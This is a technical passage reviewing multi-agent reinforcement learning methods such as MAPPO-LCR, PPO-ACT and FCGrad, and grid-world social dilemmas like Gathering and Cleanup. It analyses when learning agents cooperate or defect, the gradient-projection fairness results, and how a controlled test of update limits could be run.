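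*MAPPO-LCR* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) adds a local cooperation reward to multi-agent PPO, in which a central critic takes the entire lattice as input. An agent earns an extra 0.75 for every cooperator in the group centred on it, including itself. Cooperating therefore earns the agent 0.75 more than before, which lowers the break-even point from $r=5$ to $r=4.25$. In the experiments, all agents defected at $r=4.3$ and all cooperated at $r=4.4$.

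With the central critic alone, agents still switched from defecting to cooperating at $r=5$. The critic made the results at that value less variable than those of ordinary PPO, but it did not lead agents to cooperate where defecting had the higher payoff. This fits the earlier finding that better estimates of a learner's own gradient do not change its direction.

Stronger exploration produced some cooperation below $r=5$ with the central critic alone, but slowed the approach to full cooperation above 5. As with exploration in the single-round prisoner's dilemma, these agents may have cooperated only by mistake.

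The next table compares each modified method with the same kind of learner without the modification. For PPO-ACT and TUC-PPO, the figures are the share of runs that ended in cooperation, estimated from the midpoints of the published intervals.

| Method | Enhancement factor | Without the addition | With the addition | Is the reward still the agent's own payoff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-ACT | 4.0 | 0% | About 78% of runs | Yes |
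| TUC-PPO | 3.5 | 0% | About 86% of runs | No, it includes a team reward |
| GRPO-GCC | 4.0 | 0% | Over 90% of agents in the run shown | No, it depends on the global cooperation rate |
| MAPPO-LCR | 4.4 | 0% | 100% of agents | No, it includes a bonus for local cooperation |

### One policy for 40,000 agents

None of these experiments used fully independent learners. Yang and colleagues state that all agents in MAPPO-LCR share one set of policy parameters, and the published algorithms for the other three methods also update a single policy for the whole lattice. The agents can act differently only because they observe different situations or sample different actions from the policy.

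Sharing a policy does not by itself make agents take each other's payoffs into account. Each sample still links an action to the payoff of the agent that took it, so the average gradient from a single round points towards defection when $r$ is below 5. But sharing does combine the experience of 40,000 agents and prevent some from learning more slowly than others. In the populations that Wolfe and Plotkin studied, differences in learning speed allowed cooperation to develop.

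The agents in TUC-PPO and MAPPO-LCR also observe the cooperation rate of the whole population, whereas an independent learner would know only its own part of the lattice. Even the plain learners in these experiments therefore had more in common than agents trained separately by different parties.

### Independent learners in grid worlds

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced two of the early grid-world dilemmas. Its agents were fully independent learners. They did not use a trust region, and each trained its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of every action.

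Leibo and colleagues classified whole policies in grid worlds as cooperative or defecting by how they behaved, because no single action in a grid world means "cooperate" or "defect". They called a game a sequential social dilemma if its cooperative and defecting policies produced long-term payoffs with the structure of a social dilemma.

In one of their games, Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 each. A player can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a while. Hitting the other player earns nothing directly, but it leaves more apples for the shooter. The researchers counted frequent use of the beam as defection. They varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a removed player stayed out, and trained the agents for 40 million steps under each condition.

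The agents used the beam to remove rivals more often when apples were scarcer or removals lasted longer. When learning changed how often they used it, they almost always used it more. Abundant apples also reduce the gain from removing a rival, so the less aggressive agents may not have had to overcome a temptation to defect.

Leibo and colleagues found the underlying payoffs by taking policies trained under the calmest and most aggressive conditions and playing them against each other. The resulting two-by-two table was a prisoner's dilemma. So was the table for their other game, Wolfpack, in which two wolves hunt prey and both earn a reward if they are close together at the capture. The wolves hunted together more often when the group reward was larger or when a wolf could be farther away and still share it.

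Leibo and colleagues found a change that encouraged cooperation in one game and discouraged it in the other, although both games reduce to the same kind of payoff table. A payoff table shows what trained policies earn against each other but not how hard each policy is to learn, so results from the matrix games in earlier sections may not carry over to grid worlds.

More recent experiments have replaced deep Q-networks with PPO. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, based all the methods they compared on independent PPO, including one in which agents maximised only their own rewards. They tested the methods in two four-player games. In Cleanup, apples stop growing if too much waste builds up, but cleaning earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when agents have picked too many nearby.

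Agents that maximised only their own rewards failed to learn effectively in Cleanup and did poorly in Harvest. Clipped updates were evidently not enough to make them maintain a shared resource.

### How FCGrad combines two gradients

Kim and Sycara developed FCGrad to improve the group's return without leaving some agents far behind. Each agent calculates one gradient for its own return, $g_{\text{ind}}$, and one for the average return of all agents, $g_{\text{col}}$. If the two do not conflict, meaning that their inner product is at least zero, the agent follows a weighted sum of them. If they conflict, FCGrad gives priority to whichever return is lower. For an agent that earns less than the average, the update is

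$$\tilde g_{\text{ind}} = g_{\text{ind}}-\frac{\langle g_{\text{ind}},g_{\text{col}}\rangle}{\|g_{\text{col}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{col}}.$$

This removes the part of the agent's own gradient that would lower the average return. For example, if $g_{\text{ind}}=(-2,1)$ and $g_{\text{col}}=(1,1)$, their inner product is −1, so they conflict, and the update becomes $(-1.5,1.5)$. A small step in this direction raises the agent's own return and, to first order, leaves the average unchanged. If the agent earned more than the average, FCGrad would instead adjust the collective gradient to $(0.6,1.2)$, which raises the average and, to first order, leaves the agent's own return unchanged.

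In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, this rule can stop learning. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and both agents cooperating half the time, the gradient of an agent's own return is −1.5 and the gradient of the collective return is +1. If the policy has only one parameter, any change lowers one of the two returns, so the FCGrad update is zero. Both agents keep cooperating half the time, which is better than mutual defection but worse than mutual cooperation.

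Kim and Sycara state that neither return decreases for small enough steps, but this guarantee holds only to first order. When a step leaves one return unchanged to first order, that return's curvature can still make it fall slightly.

The guarantee also covers only the effect of an agent's own update on its return. With two agents, if agent 2's update raises its own return and keeps the average constant, agent 1's return must fall by the same amount. FCGrad makes agents account for their effect on the group average, but it does not protect each agent from the others' updates.

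A second theorem states that the gap between an agent's own return and the average goes to zero if the steps shrink and gradient conflicts keep recurring while a gap remains. Kim and Sycara acknowledge that conflicts may not recur in practice. Equal returns can also be poor, since two agents that always defect earn the same.

### Fairness and returns in the experiments

Kim and Sycara's third game was the coin game, with the same gain of 1 and loss of 2 as before, but with 15 out of 16 coins green. If the agents take every coin and split them evenly, the green agent loses about 0.44 per coin on average and the red agent gains as much. If each takes only its own colour, the green agent gains about 0.94 and the red agent 0.06. As these figures suggest, the red agent did better in the experiment when both agents maximised their own rewards, and the green agent when both maximised the average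 of the two rewards.

The next table gives the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when all agents earn the same. Kim and Sycara averaged the results over four random seeds.

| What the agents follow | Uneven coin game | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own return | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| The average return | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| A weighted sum of both gradients | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
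| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

FCGrad had the most equal returns of these four in every game. In Cleanup, its average return was also about as high as that of agents trained to maximise the average, where one agent took most of the apples while another mostly cleaned. In Cleanup and the coin game, the weighted sum of the two gradients without FCGrad's adjustment already removed most of the inequality, so much of the improvement in fairness came simply from combining the gradients.

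In FCGrad, each agent trains two value networks, one for its own return and one for the average return. It needs every other agent's rewards to calculate the average, but it does not need their parameters or gradients, or a central critic. FCGrad therefore meets the no-communication condition only if agents can observe one another's rewards. It also depends on agents adopting it, even though an agent that earns more than the average gives up chances to raise its own return further.

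### Varying only the update limit

Measuring the effect of a trust region requires an experiment that changes only the size of the allowed update. None of the comparisons above does this. The four public goods studies add a curriculum, a reward or a critic, and the methods compared with FCGrad differ in their rewards or in how they combine gradients. Comparing PPO with Q-learning or imitation changes the entire learning rule.

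Yang and colleagues came closest to a controlled test by varying the weight of the KL penalty in plain GRPO, which limits how far the policy moves from its reference. At every weight they tried, no agents cooperated below $r=5$ and all cooperated above it. The weight mattered only at exactly $r=5$, where both actions give the same payoff. There, an intermediate weight produced the most cooperation.

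The same study varied the number of sampled actions, which affects the noise in the advantage estimates, and the number of updates on each batch, which affects how far the policy moves. These settings also mattered only at $r=5$. This supports the argument that neither smaller updates nor less noise can change the outcome when defecting is always more profitable. It provides little evidence about games like the stag hunt, where the best action depends on what the others do.

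There is less evidence on clipping itself. Yang and colleagues write that the clipping range had no impact on PPO-ACT "within common ranges", but they give no data and do not list the values they tried. They do show that cooperation in the second stage was most successful at a learning rate of 0.001 and less successful at smaller and larger rates. Smaller steps therefore did not simply preserve the cooperation from the first stage. But the learning rate also changes how quickly the critic learns, so this result does not isolate the effect of the policy's update size.

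The policy penalties that Zhao and colleagues compared do not settle the question for naive learners either, because their agents anticipated each other's learning.

A cleaner test could start from PPO-ACT. Researchers could save one network after the first stage, lower $r$ to 4, and continue training copies with different clipping ranges, holding everything else fixed and recording how long cooperation lasts in each. Because the saved policy may never defect, they should repeat the test with 1 per cent of moves replaced by defection. If cooperation lasted only without these forced defections, the likely reason would be a lack of exploration.
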